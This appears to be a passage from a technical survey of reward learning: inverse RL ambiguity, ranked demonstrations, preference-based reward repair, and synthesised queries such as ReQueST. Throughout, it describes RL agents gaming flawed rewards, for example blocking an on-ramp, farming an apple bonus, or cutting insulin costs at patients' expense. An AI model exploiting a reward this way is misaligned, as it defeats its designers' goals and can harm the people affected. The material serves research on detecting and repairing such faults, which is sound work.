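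*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why demonstrated behaviour doesn't identify a single reward function. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one. Rescaling a reward function leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The same behaviour can also be optimal under two reward functions that differ in substance.

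A substantive difference between reward functions that fit the same demonstrations can matter when conditions change. Suppose a delivery van can reach its destination in four steps by road or six through a public garden. Two reward functions deduct 1 point per step, but only one also deducts 10 points for entering the garden. The road is the best route under both, so demonstrations of good driving fit both equally well. If roadworks then lengthen the road to eight steps, the reward function without the garden deduction sends the van through the garden. The demonstrations could not reveal this fault because nobody in them drove through the garden.

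More demonstrations of the same kind do not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They show that, for a class of problems in which the agent's choices are partly random, demonstrations with a second discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment can resolve the ambiguity. In the van example, a demonstration during the roadworks would resolve it, because a good driver would take the eight-step road.

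The ambiguity doesn't always need resolving. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer who only wants an optimal policy needs only a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Both of the van's reward functions meet that standard until the roadworks start.

### What demonstrations can test

Demonstrations are useful for catching a reward function that scores good behaviour too low. If a second person records the folder task using the keyboard shortcut, the one-action reward gives that step 0, which exposes the fault. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, uses several recordings of each task for this reason. It merges them into a graph of screens and actions, and an agent passes if its actions lead through the graph to the end of the task.

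Recorded demonstrations are a poor way to detect a reward function that scores bad behaviour too high, as Mirage did in the maze task. To detect this error, the test set needs behaviour worse than the demonstrations and a judgment that it is worse.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any set of demonstrations look optimal, but a single judgment that one demonstration is better than another rules it out. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to give higher returns to higher-ranked demonstrations. They tested it on video games and simulated robots, in some cases using only nine poor runs from agents early in training as demonstrations. Agents trained on the learned rewards often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

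The choice of pairs still matters, and the useful comparison is between bad behaviour and mediocre behaviour. Both reward functions already rank the van's four-step road trip above the garden trip, so that ranking doesn't separate them. Ranking an eight-step road trip above the garden trip does, because only the reward function with the deduction agrees. It gives the road trip −8 and the garden trip −16, while the one without the deduction gives them −8 and −6.

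A program can produce poor demonstrations and rank them without a person's help. D-REX, the method in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, then makes it act at random on a fraction of steps, called the noise level. It ranks the runs by noise level, assuming that more noise means worse behaviour. In two simulated running tasks, the best agents trained on rewards learned from these rankings beat the best demonstration by 77% and 418%.

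*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns against assuming that performance falls steadily with noise in more complex tasks. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) instead estimates how performance changes with noise, and its method outperformed D-REX by an average of 87.5% on three robotics tasks.

Random noise also produces a limited kind of bad behaviour. A computer-use agent that clicks at random usually fails in ways that even a weak reward function can detect. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) presents a test set of 321 desktop runs by two trained agents, split fairly evenly between successes and failures. Some of the failures look right on the screen but leave the computer in the wrong state. A reward function that scores runs from screenshots could easily overrate these failures, and neither careful demonstrations nor random clicks are likely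 to include them.

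## Comparing the optimised policy with a trusted one to repair a reward

An agent trained on a reward function is likely to produce the failures that the function overrates, which demonstrations and random behaviour often lack. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which uses such an agent to repair a designer's hand-written reward function. PBRR pairs the agent's behaviour with that of a policy the designer already has, and learns a correction from preferences between the two.

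### The repair loop

The designer supplies a proxy reward function, which is an approximate statement of the goal, and a reference policy, such as an existing controller or an imitation of a few demonstrations. Each round then has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward function, which in the first round is the proxy itself.
2. Record k trajectories from this optimised policy and k from the reference policy.
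3. Ask which is better in each of the k² pairs that match an optimised trajectory with a reference one.
4. Fit a correction to all the preferences collected so far and add it to the proxy.

The correction g is a neural network that gives a number to each transition, so the reward function for the next round is

r_new(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

If the proxy is wrong about only a few transitions, learning g may take far fewer preferences than learning a whole reward function.

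In the traffic simulator from the first section, the proxy is average speed but the designer wants short commutes. Under a policy trained on the proxy, the autonomous cars block an on-ramp, which keeps the highway fast because no other vehicles can join it. The reference policy imitates ordinary driving and lets other vehicles merge. The proxy gives the blocked ramp the higher return, but the designer would prefer the ordinary run, so comparing this pair exposes the fault in the proxy.

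Pairs from either policy alone would be less informative than pairs with one run from each. A preference between two runs reveals little about whether blocking the ramp is acceptable when neither run blocks it, as in ordinary driving, or when both do, as with the optimised policy. If the optimised policy blocks the ramp in nearly every run, almost every mixed pair shows the flaw, so a few pairs are enough to find it, though learning a good correction takes more.

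### Lowering the score of bad behaviour

A disagreement doesn't show which of the two trajectories has the wrong score. Suppose an agent chooses once from four options, and the reference policy always picks C.

| Option | Proxy reward | True reward, first case | True reward, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| C (reference) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The first optimised policy picks A, but a person prefers C. A correction can fix this ranking by lowering A's reward or raising C's. If it lowers A's reward below 3, the next policy picks D, which is the best option in the first case. If it raises C's reward above 10, the next policy picks C, as the reference policy does, so the loop compares C with itself and gains no more information.

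PBRR therefore fits the correction with a loss that has three parts:

L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

L_pref is the standard cross-entropy loss, which trains the corrected reward function to match the preferences. L⁻ applies to pairs that the original proxy ranks wrongly. It is the average of g(τ)² over the preferred trajectories, where g(τ) is the discounted sum of the corrections along a trajectory. It therefore discourages raising the reward for C but not lowering the reward for A. L⁺ applies to pairs that the proxy ranks correctly, and discourages corrections to either trajectory.

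These two terms are based on the assumption that the proxy scores some bad behaviour too high and good behaviour about right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known examples of reward hacking fit this description. They call a proxy overly optimistic if its reward is at least the true reward on every transition. A proxy could meet that definition if a large enough constant were added to all its rewards, which wouldn't change its ranking of trajectories of equal length, so the useful part of the assumption is that the proxy overrates bad behaviour relative to good.

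L⁺ also assumes that a reward function that ranks a pair correctly has the right rewards within that pair. The audited driving rewards give reason to doubt this, since most of them ranked arriving above crashing but also ranked crashing above staying parked. PBRR limits the effect of this assumption by setting the weights on both loss terms to 10 divided by the number of pairs the proxy ranks correctly, so the terms count for less as such pairs accumulate.

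The second case in the table shows a remaining weakness. After the correction to A, the policy again picks D. A person prefers D to C, and the reward function ranks them the same way, so nothing prompts another correction. The agent never tries B, the best option, because the proxy scores it too low. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this kind of failure themselves.

### A fallback and its guarantee

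The full algorithm has a fallback for such cases. It tracks every policy that could still be the best, given the preferences so far, and finds the two that differ most in ways earlier comparisons have left uncertain. It compares those two instead of the usual pair if the optimised or reference policy can no longer be the best, or if the usual pair differs too little. The designer sets this threshold with the tolerance C₁. With C₁ = 2, the usual pair must differ by more than half the maximum difference. In the example, B would still be a candidate, so the fallback could bring it into a comparison.

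Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, with this fallback, total regret after T rounds grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Regret here is the true return that the compared policies lose relative to the best policy, added up over all rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore roughly halves the bound on the average loss per round. An earlier method that always explores the most uncertain pair has the same rate. The proof assumes that a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of known features, with bounded features and weights, and that preferences follow the logistic formula for differences in return. If the designer doesn't know how the environment behaves, the bound also depends on the number of states and actions, which must be finite.

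They checked the rate in three random tasks with six states each, and regret grew more slowly than √T over the second half of 50,000 rounds. They had to set the margin for ruling out policies far below the theorem's value, because at that value the algorithm would never have ruled out any policy.

None of this applies to the version in their main experiments. Keeping track of all the policies that might be best is intractable when the reward function is a neural network, so they switched the fallback off and always used the optimised and reference policies. A different theorem shows that, in this version, if the optimised policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy.

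The previous round already compared the unchanged policy's trajectories with the reference policy's, and the corrected reward function agrees with the person on every pair. Since the policy is optimal for that function, the function ranks no reference trajectory above the policy's, so the person doesn't either. This requires error-free preferences based on regret, comparisons that include every trajectory either policy can produce, and a corrected reward function that fits every comparison. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will settle, and it allows the policy to settle on D when B is better.

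### Tests in four simulators

The experiments used four tasks in which optimising the proxy leads to clearly bad behaviour.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | What the optimised policy does | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |
| Highway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp | 361 |
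| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | Puts treatment costs first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Omits the political cost | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |

Three of the reference policies imitated existing behaviour: past government responses to the pandemic, a standard insulin controller and a model of human driving. The fourth had learned to water only a few of the tomatoes. A program used the true reward to supply all the preferences, with random errors that were more common when two trajectories had similar values.

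Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five alternatives. One optimised the unrepaired proxy but penalised departures from the reference policy. Two learned a reward function from scratch, and two learned a correction with the standard loss. In each of these two groups, one method chose pairs on which several learned models' predictions differed most, and the other compared the reference policy with a policy penalised for departing from it.

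After two corrections, PBRR was ahead of every alternative in three of the four tasks and level with one of the methods that learned from scratch in the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policy in each. The other methods often got worse after receiving more preferences, which is a practical problem for a designer who has no true reward with which to detect a bad round.

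The first results came from three runs per method. With nine runs, PBRR was significantly better than every learning-based alternative in at least one round in each of three tasks, again excluding traffic. This is a fairly lenient standard, because each task has several rounds in which a difference could be significant. The averages also include only the middle five of the nine runs, so they show little about how badly the worst runs went.

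PBRR also worked when the proxy was too harsh. In the tomato task, a proxy that penalised watering three of the tomatoes took more preferences to repair, but performance still became nearly optimal. In the traffic task, PBRR needed only one round to repair a proxy that lacked the reward for speed. The pandemic test is less convincing because its proxy cut the penalty for critical cases to a twentieth. This raises the reward, so the proxy still counts as optimistic under the formal definition. PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance when the proxy was a random neural network with no information about the task.

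### The effect of the pairs and of the loss

PBRR changes both the pairs and the loss, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied them separately. With PBRR's pairs but the standard loss, performance was lower and less stable in all four tasks. In the tomato grid, the standard loss raised the reward for the three tomatoes that the reference policy waters, and the agent then watered only those, as in the example where raising C stalls the loop.

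The two alternatives that learn a correction still did worse than PBRR when given its loss, except in traffic. One of them takes its pairs of trajectories only from the optimised policy. In the tomato grid with the standard loss, all of that policy's trajectories headed for the sprinkler, and the preferred ones happened to pass more tomatoes on the way. The correction therefore raised the reward around the route to the sprinkler, which gave the agent even less incentive to visit the upper half of the grid. More preferences of the same kind didn't help.

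The other alternative does compare the optimised policy with the reference policy, but it penalises the optimised policy for straying from the reference. Its weaker results suggest that the optimised policy also has to be free to exploit the reward function. Otherwise the comparison may not include the behaviour that needs correcting.

Another test replaced half of PBRR's pairs with pairs in which both runs came from the optimised policy. Later results declined in the insulin task. Early results were worse in the tomato and pandemic tasks, but in the pandemic task the mixed set eventually did better than the original one. Once a policy is reasonably good, comparisons among its own runs may help refine it.

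The reference policy doesn't have to be good. Replacing it with a randomly initialised policy left performance largely unchanged, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the random policy's coverage of states and actions. It probably also helps that the exploited proxies led to behaviour so bad that even random behaviour was preferable. A proxy with a milder fault might need a better reference policy to produce a disagreement.

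### Preferences from the start of training only

The case for collecting preferences as the policy changes goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. They trained a reward model and a policy side by side, using comparisons between clips one or two seconds long. To test whether the timing of the comparisons mattered, they also trained reward models on comparisons gathered only at the beginning. A program used the true reward to choose between the clips. Both schedules used the same number of comparisons, 700 for simulated robots and, with minor exceptions, 5,500 for Atari games.

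The reward models trained only on early comparisons did poorly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues explain that the policy's behaviour changes during training, so a reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward. The early clips came from an untrained policy, so they would have given the model few examples of skilled play.

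The later paper *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a baseline that freezes a reward model after an initial phase while the agent keeps learning. The frozen model worked when the initial data already captured the true reward. In a version of the tomato task, however, the observed return rose far above what the true reward allows while true performance fell. A designer usually can't tell in advance whether the initial data are enough.

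### Training a fresh policy on the finished reward

Collecting preferences throughout training doesn't guarantee a reward function that works for another agent. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agents' predicted reward rose while their game scores collapsed, and they did much worse than agents trained alongside the reward model.

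During the original training, new preferences could correct an exploit once it became common in the agent's behaviour. With the frozen model, new preferences could not correct exploits, and the researchers found persistent reward hacking only under frozen feedback. The original agents' good scores therefore depended partly on continuing corrections.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied what makes this failure worse. They collected 2,000 comparisons per run in HalfCheetah, the simulated running task, but varied how long the original agent trained between batches, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five fresh agents on each. Training the original agent for longer improved its performance but made the fresh agents perform worse.

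One possible reason is that most of the clips showed good running with 8 million steps, whereas with 1 million they covered the range from bad to good more evenly. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that with 8 million steps the reward model fits good running closely but gives poor guidance to a fresh agent, which has to get through bad and middling behaviour first. If so, a test set drawn from an excellent policy, much like a set of demonstrations, contains too little of that behaviour. The effect isn't universal, since longer training didn't harm fresh agents in a small grid world, even though the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards eventually grew.

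They found a second cause in a grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely went outside, so the data hardly constrained the reward there, and single neural networks sometimes gave outside squares a higher reward than any inside. Some fresh agents went to those squares and earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five networks, these mistakenly high rewards shrank and every fresh agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so watching them would not have revealed the difference.

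Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied the same test to their repaired reward functions. Fresh policies reached near-optimal performance in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. Training for longer than in the repair loop didn't hurt performance in the traffic task and improved it in the pandemic task, but eventually made it worse in the insulin task. The repaired insulin reward probably still had a flaw that the shorter training runs hadn't exposed.

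### What the loop leaves out and what it costs

PBRR corrects only the faults that its own training procedure finds, and small choices in that procedure can make it miss some. In three tasks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started each new policy as a copy of the reference policy. In the tomato task, they saw no reward hacking under the flawed proxy when they started from a copy, so a designer who used one would have found nothing to repair. They started from random weights instead.

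The size of the agent's model matters too. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), an earlier study of reward hacking in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks, examines nine flawed proxies. Optimising the proxy lowered the true reward in five cases, and in four the agent's behaviour changed suddenly as its model grew. A reward function could therefore pass a check with a small model even though a larger one will exploit it. Optimising for longer can have a similar effect, as happens with the reward models used to train language models.

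Every round requires another training run. To make this practical, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shortened training and used smaller batches, after confirming that the resulting policies still exploited the proxies. In Gran Turismo 7, where a full-strength agent takes about ten days to train, five rounds would take about 50 days.

The judgments could also take a long time. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took 3–5 seconds per pair of clips. At that rate, judging the 6,241 pairs in one round of the pandemic task would take 5 to 9 hours, and a person would need much longer to compare two whole pandemics than to compare two-second clips. The pairs come from only 158 trajectories, so a designer with human judges might save time by asking about fewer pairs. How well PBRR would work with fewer pairs, or with people instead of simulated answers, is an open question.

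Finally, this method requires running the harmful policy to record what it does. In the insulin task, simulated patients could die during these recordings. Nobody could collect such data from real patients, and a simulator can show only the harms its builders included. Running a random reference policy would also be dangerous. Where running either policy is unsafe, designers can ask people about invented trajectories instead.

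## Asking people about invented behaviours that no agent has produced

Knox and colleagues invented the three trips in their driving audit by hand. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) used a program instead. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), uses a model of the environment to construct trajectories that are likely to reveal errors in a learned reward function. A person judges these trajectories, and no agent has to carry them out.

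### How ReQueST constructs a trajectory

The environment model has two parts. One gives the probability of each starting state, and the other, called a dynamics model, predicts the next state from the current state and action. Reddy and colleagues mostly trained these on recordings of random behaviour, but suggest that safe demonstrations and records of past failures could serve too. Together, the two parts give the probability of a whole trajectory τ:

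p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × … × p(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})

A person labels each transition in an invented trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral. The reward model is an ensemble of neural networks that learn to predict these labels. Each label has a fixed reward (in one task, 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral), and the predicted reward is the average of the three rewards, weighted by the ensemble's probabilities. After each round of labelling, the program retrains the networks and constructs new trajectories.

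The person can stop when the highest-scoring trajectories look good, the lowest-scoring ones look bad, and the ones the networks disagree about are also hard for a person to judge. The labels therefore help both train and check the reward model. A designer could use most of the same searches to check a finished reward function.

### Four search targets

In each round, the program constructs one trajectory for each of four targets.

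| Target | What the program maximises | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted reward | The sum of predicted rewards | Bad behaviour that scores too high |
| Lowest predicted reward | Minus that sum | Acceptable behaviour that scores too low |
| Greatest disagreement | The average divergence of each network's prediction from the ensemble's | Mistakes about behaviour that the labels so far leave open |
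| Greatest novelty | The distance from trajectories that already have labels | Mistakes that all the networks share because they have no nearby labels |

Mirage, the flawed reward function in the maze task, overrates one spot. Searching for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward would expose this flaw without a training run, provided the search is thorough and the environment model includes that spot.

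The search for the lowest predicted reward also adds examples of unsafe states, which was its main purpose for Reddy and colleagues. Ordinary behaviour contains few of these states, so a reward model trained on it has little chance to learn what they look like.

The disagreement target uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are the same. Suppose two of four networks give a transition a probability of 1 of being good, and the other two give it a probability of 1 of being unsafe. The average prediction is then 50:50, and the disagreement is ln 2, or about 0.69. If all four networks predict 50:50, the disagreement is 0 despite the uncertainty in each prediction. It is also 0 if all four give a probability of 1 to the same wrong label, which is why the novelty target is useful.

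### Informative or realistic

A program that only pursued these targets could produce nonsense, such as a car that jumps across the track between frames. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) is the score for one of the four targets, and λ determines how much realism counts. An invented example with two trajectories illustrates the trade-off.

| Trajectory | J(τ) | log p(τ) | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 |
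|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car drifts to the edge of the road | 2 | −5 | 2 | 1.5 | −3 |
| Car jumps into a field | 6 | −25 | 6 | 3.5 | −19 |

The program chooses the jump when λ is below 0.2 and the drift when λ is above 0.2. The jump may be more informative, but a person may not understand what it shows, and an agent may never face anything like it.

The formula for p(τ) doesn't include the probability that an agent would choose these actions, so the penalty applies only to unlikely starting states and implausible transitions. Steering off the road on purpose is not penalised as long as what follows is likely under the dynamics model. A trajectory can therefore be realistic in this sense even if no existing policy would produce it.

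At λ = 0, the program can choose any sequence of states. Reddy and colleagues use λ = ∞ for the opposite extreme, in which the program chooses only the actions and the dynamics model fills in the states.

### A trap far from the training start

The clearest test of ReQueST was a navigation task in a square with sides of length 1. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner, near the goal. During testing, it started in the upper right corner, beside a trap that it had to go around.

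Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines whose queries were limited to behaviour from the training environment. One used on-policy rollouts from an agent maximising the current reward model, and the other used random actions. A program with access to the true rewards supplied all the labels.

| Source of behaviour | Unsafe states recognised | Test runs that ended in the trap |
|---|---|---|
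| On-policy rollouts | None | 75% |
| Random actions | None | 75% |
| ReQueST | 100% | None |

The baseline agents never reached the goal in the test, even when they avoided the trap. Their training data rarely included the trap because of where the agent started. Each step is at most 0.01 long, so an episode of 1,000 random steps typically moves the agent at most about 0.3 from its start. The on-policy agent could have travelled further, but doing so probably wouldn't have increased its reward, since it could already collect the maximum at the nearby goal.

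The reward model was first trained on a few demonstrations, in which states were neutral on the way to the goal and good inside it. The goal was up and to the right of the start, and the model wrongly extrapolated that going further in that direction was also good. ReQueST's first searches for high reward therefore led to the upper right corner, where the simulated person labelled the states neutral. Later searches for high reward led to the goal, and searches for low reward led to the trap. The networks' predictions differed most at the boundaries of these two regions.

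This experiment was favourable to ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues designed it as a sanity check in which λ = 0 should work and λ = ∞ should fail. Each invented trajectory was a single jump from the start to any position in the square, which no real agent could make. The researchers also wrote the dynamics model by hand. The experiment shows the value of asking about places that training doesn't reach, but it doesn't show that a learned model could depict them.

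### Car Racing and tests under training conditions

Car Racing, a video game seen from above, is harder because the states are images and the program has to learn the environment model. ReQueST again did better than both baselines, and did best with λ = ∞. With other settings, the constructed clips were incomprehensible even at high λ, until Reddy and colleagues added further restrictions, such as starting each clip from a real image.

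The car started from the same distribution of states in training and testing, so different starting states don't explain this result. Reddy and colleagues attribute it mostly to the baselines' lack of variety. They say the baselines rarely drove off the road, so the resulting reward models couldn't reliably distinguish good, neutral and unsafe driving.

ReQueST did no better than the baselines when Reddy and colleagues evaluated the navigation agents from the same starting point as in training, or when they tested digit recognition on the same digits as in the training environment. Under those conditions, real trajectories already covered what the reward model or classifier had to learn, and invented ones used up labels on states that didn't matter.

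Reddy and colleagues also dropped each target in turn to see how much it contributed:

- In navigation, only the loss of the disagreement target reduced performance.
- In Car Racing, the loss of the search for low reward did the most damage, because unsafe driving is rare unless a program looks for it.
- In digit recognition, which used only two targets, disagreement was useful throughout. Novelty helped at first but later wasted labels on images that looked alike.

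Dropping the search for high reward did no harm in navigation, even though that search had found the error in the upper right corner. The novelty target also leads to the corners, so it may have found the same error. The measure of success may matter too, because it was accuracy over positions spread evenly across the square, which gives no extra weight to the few positions an agent would seek out. The ablation is therefore weak evidence about which target is best at catching reward hacking.

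A simpler alternative is to sample from the environment model at random. This method learned more slowly than ReQueST in navigation and digit recognition, and did clearly worse in Car Racing. All these comparisons used only three random seeds.

### What the environment model leaves out

ReQueST can only show states that the environment model can represent. In the digit task, the training environment contained the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment contained 0 to 4, but Reddy and colleagues trained the image model on all ten. A model trained only on 5 to 9 would probably not have generated the digits 0 to 4.

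The navigation task avoided this problem because a state was just a pair of coordinates. The program could pick a position inside the trap without any information about the trap, and the simulated person recognised the trap. With video, a person can label the trap only if it appears on the screen.

Showing people near misses is sometimes enough. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people in a simulated 3D world, where an agent must collect apples without falling off a platform. When they removed every recording of a fall from the environment model's data and repeated the procedure, the agent was about as safe as before. People had marked clips as bad whenever the agent came close to the edge, so the model didn't need to show a fall. Rahtz and colleagues note that some dangers come with no such warning, as when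 a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor.

Unusual actions can also make a video model less accurate. A program can check a predicted video against a real one only if a robot has carried out the same actions. In *DreamTrue* (2026), people mark defects in robot videos that several models generated from both recorded and altered actions. Another model learns to predict these defects and provides a reward for improving the video generator. People's labels assess whether a video is faithful, which must be established before anyone can usefully judge the robot's behaviour in it.

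### Real people and generated video

For the apple task, 20 contractors spent 160 hours exploring the world to provide data for the environment model. Scoring the invented clips took another 10 hours. The contractors drew a curve over each clip to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and another 200 came from searches for the highest and lowest predicted reward.

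The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary learning agent ate all three, but it fell off the platform more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling. Depending on the size of the platform, ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and all of its falls during training were mistakes contractors made while exploring.

The generated clips were often hard to judge. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. People were told to score a clip 0 if it was too blurry to follow, the same score as for an ordinary view with no apples, so unreadable behaviour was recorded as neutral.

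Rahtz and colleagues also kept back some of the scored clips as a test set for the reward model, but the error on these clips was a poor guide to how well the agent would perform. They attribute this mainly to the clips not representing the states that the agent visited once in use, and to inconsistency in people's scores. They instead chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual environment, which would defeat the purpose in a dangerous task. They thought a carefully made test set would have been the most principled solution, but making one for all six versions of the environment took too long.

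One failure came from a part of the reward function that the invented clips hadn't tested. Rahtz and colleagues had added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, which applied when the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and then quickly fell below 0.1. Agents learned to collect the bonus repeatedly by approaching an apple, turning sharply away and looking back. The searches that produced the clips had maximised only the learned part of the reward. Searching over the complete reward function might have revealed this behaviour before anyone used the agent.

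### Letting a person steer

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) replaced the automatic search with a person who drives inside the learned simulator. The driver explores freely and visits unsafe states on purpose, and people then judge clips of these drives.

In Car Racing, ReQueST took over three minutes to construct each 50-step clip, so the 75 clips for one of its best reward models took about four hours. A person driving the car produced enough material in five minutes. With the same kind of labels, the human-driven clips scored 25.6 on a measure of variety and ReQueST's scored 14.4. The human-driven clips also led to better driving, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.06), and there was no difference in how often the car drove on the grass.

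ReQueST did reach a few regions that the human driver missed. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that these are probably rare situations that an agent needn't prioritise. That may be true of Car Racing, but Mirage's flaw was also confined to a small region that ordinary behaviour seldom reached. A person who drives before a reward model exists cannot aim for behaviour that the model will overrate. Kazantzidis and colleagues propose training the first reward model on the driver's clips, then using a few rounds of automatic search to look for gaps.

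Their main method asks people to compare two clips and say whether either was unsafe. Two annotators were given the same 600 questions, and both skipped 172 of them for reasons including visual errors and ambiguity. Skipping avoids the false neutral scores of the apple task, but it leaves the behaviour in the skipped clips unchecked. If strange behaviour is more likely to produce unreadable clips, the behaviour that most needs checking will be skipped most often.

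When both annotators answered, they disagreed on 2% of the questions that involved an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. Clear safety violations in generated video seem easier to judge than finer differences between two safe drives.

Another option is to edit an existing trajectory. *PRIMT* (2025) uses language models to write varied trajectories before training. When one trajectory is clearly preferred, it also uses them to make altered versions of that trajectory. Because only some steps change, the reward model can learn which steps mattered. This resembles the driving audit's advice to compare a trajectory with a copy that lacks one unwanted habit. However, the preferences in *PRIMT* come from AI models, so a designer can't use them to learn whether people would agree.

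### Choosing questions that people can answer

A pair of clips can be useless if the two are too similar, even when both are perfectly clear. This problem arose in earlier work on active learning, in which a program chooses the questions that should teach it the most. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) introduced a way to construct pairs of trajectories for people to compare, and tested it on driving. They started from the premise that a learned reward function depends strongly on the environments and trajectories included in its training.

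*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) describes a program that uses volume removal to choose which pairs of behaviours to ask people about. The program keeps a set of candidate reward functions, and each answer makes some of them less plausible. It picks the pair for which even the less helpful of the two possible answers would remove the most from this set. In simulated driving, this method approached the desired reward function faster than methods that didn't choose or construct their questions this way.

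Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories. The pair scores highly because every candidate reward function predicts a 50:50 answer, but the answer can't show which candidate is better. In practice the search usually stops at some other pair, but that pair may still be hard to judge, such as a robot arm moving at 4.9 versus 5.1 metres per second.

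They propose choosing the pair with the greatest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward function)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person would be under each candidate reward function, averaged over the candidates.

| Pair | Predicted answers | Volume removal | Information gain |
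|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clips | 50:50 under every candidate | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Clearly different clips | Half the candidates are certain of one clip, half of the other | 0.5 | 1 bit |

In studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot, participants found the information-gain questions easier to answer. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the resulting behaviour. ReQueST's disagreement target is information gain applied to labels, with the ensemble's networks as the candidates.

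*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) combines this rule with a learned environment model. The planner simulates many action sequences, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, samples new ones near them and repeats. The method saves some of the trajectories the planner already produces in each repetition, then chooses the most informative pairs for people to compare. The saved trajectories therefore range from poor behaviour to whatever the reward model currently rates highest, whereas those from the last repetition alone would have been nearly identical.

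### Varied pairs with moderate differences

For language models, the program usually chooses from a pool of existing answers, which takes far less work than constructing video. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight rules for choosing pairs to train reward models, using two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The best and most stable results came from two versions of a classical rule based on Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of comparisons determines a model's parameters.

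They apply the rule to the last layer of the reward model, where the reward is a weighted sum of features. If x is the difference between two answers' features and p is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first, the Fisher information of a set of pairs is

I = Σ x xᵀ p(1 − p)

The program searches for the set that maximises the determinant of this matrix. The determinant grows when the pairs differ in many features, which favours variety. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when both results are equally likely and shrinks as the result becomes more predictable. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

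With a single feature whose weight is 1, the information from one pair is x²p(1 − p), and x is also the difference in reward:

| Difference in reward | Predicted preference | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |

The most informative pair in this example has a moderate difference, with the better answer winning about 92% of the time under the model. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain result, which has no difference, or the pair with the largest difference available would provide less information.

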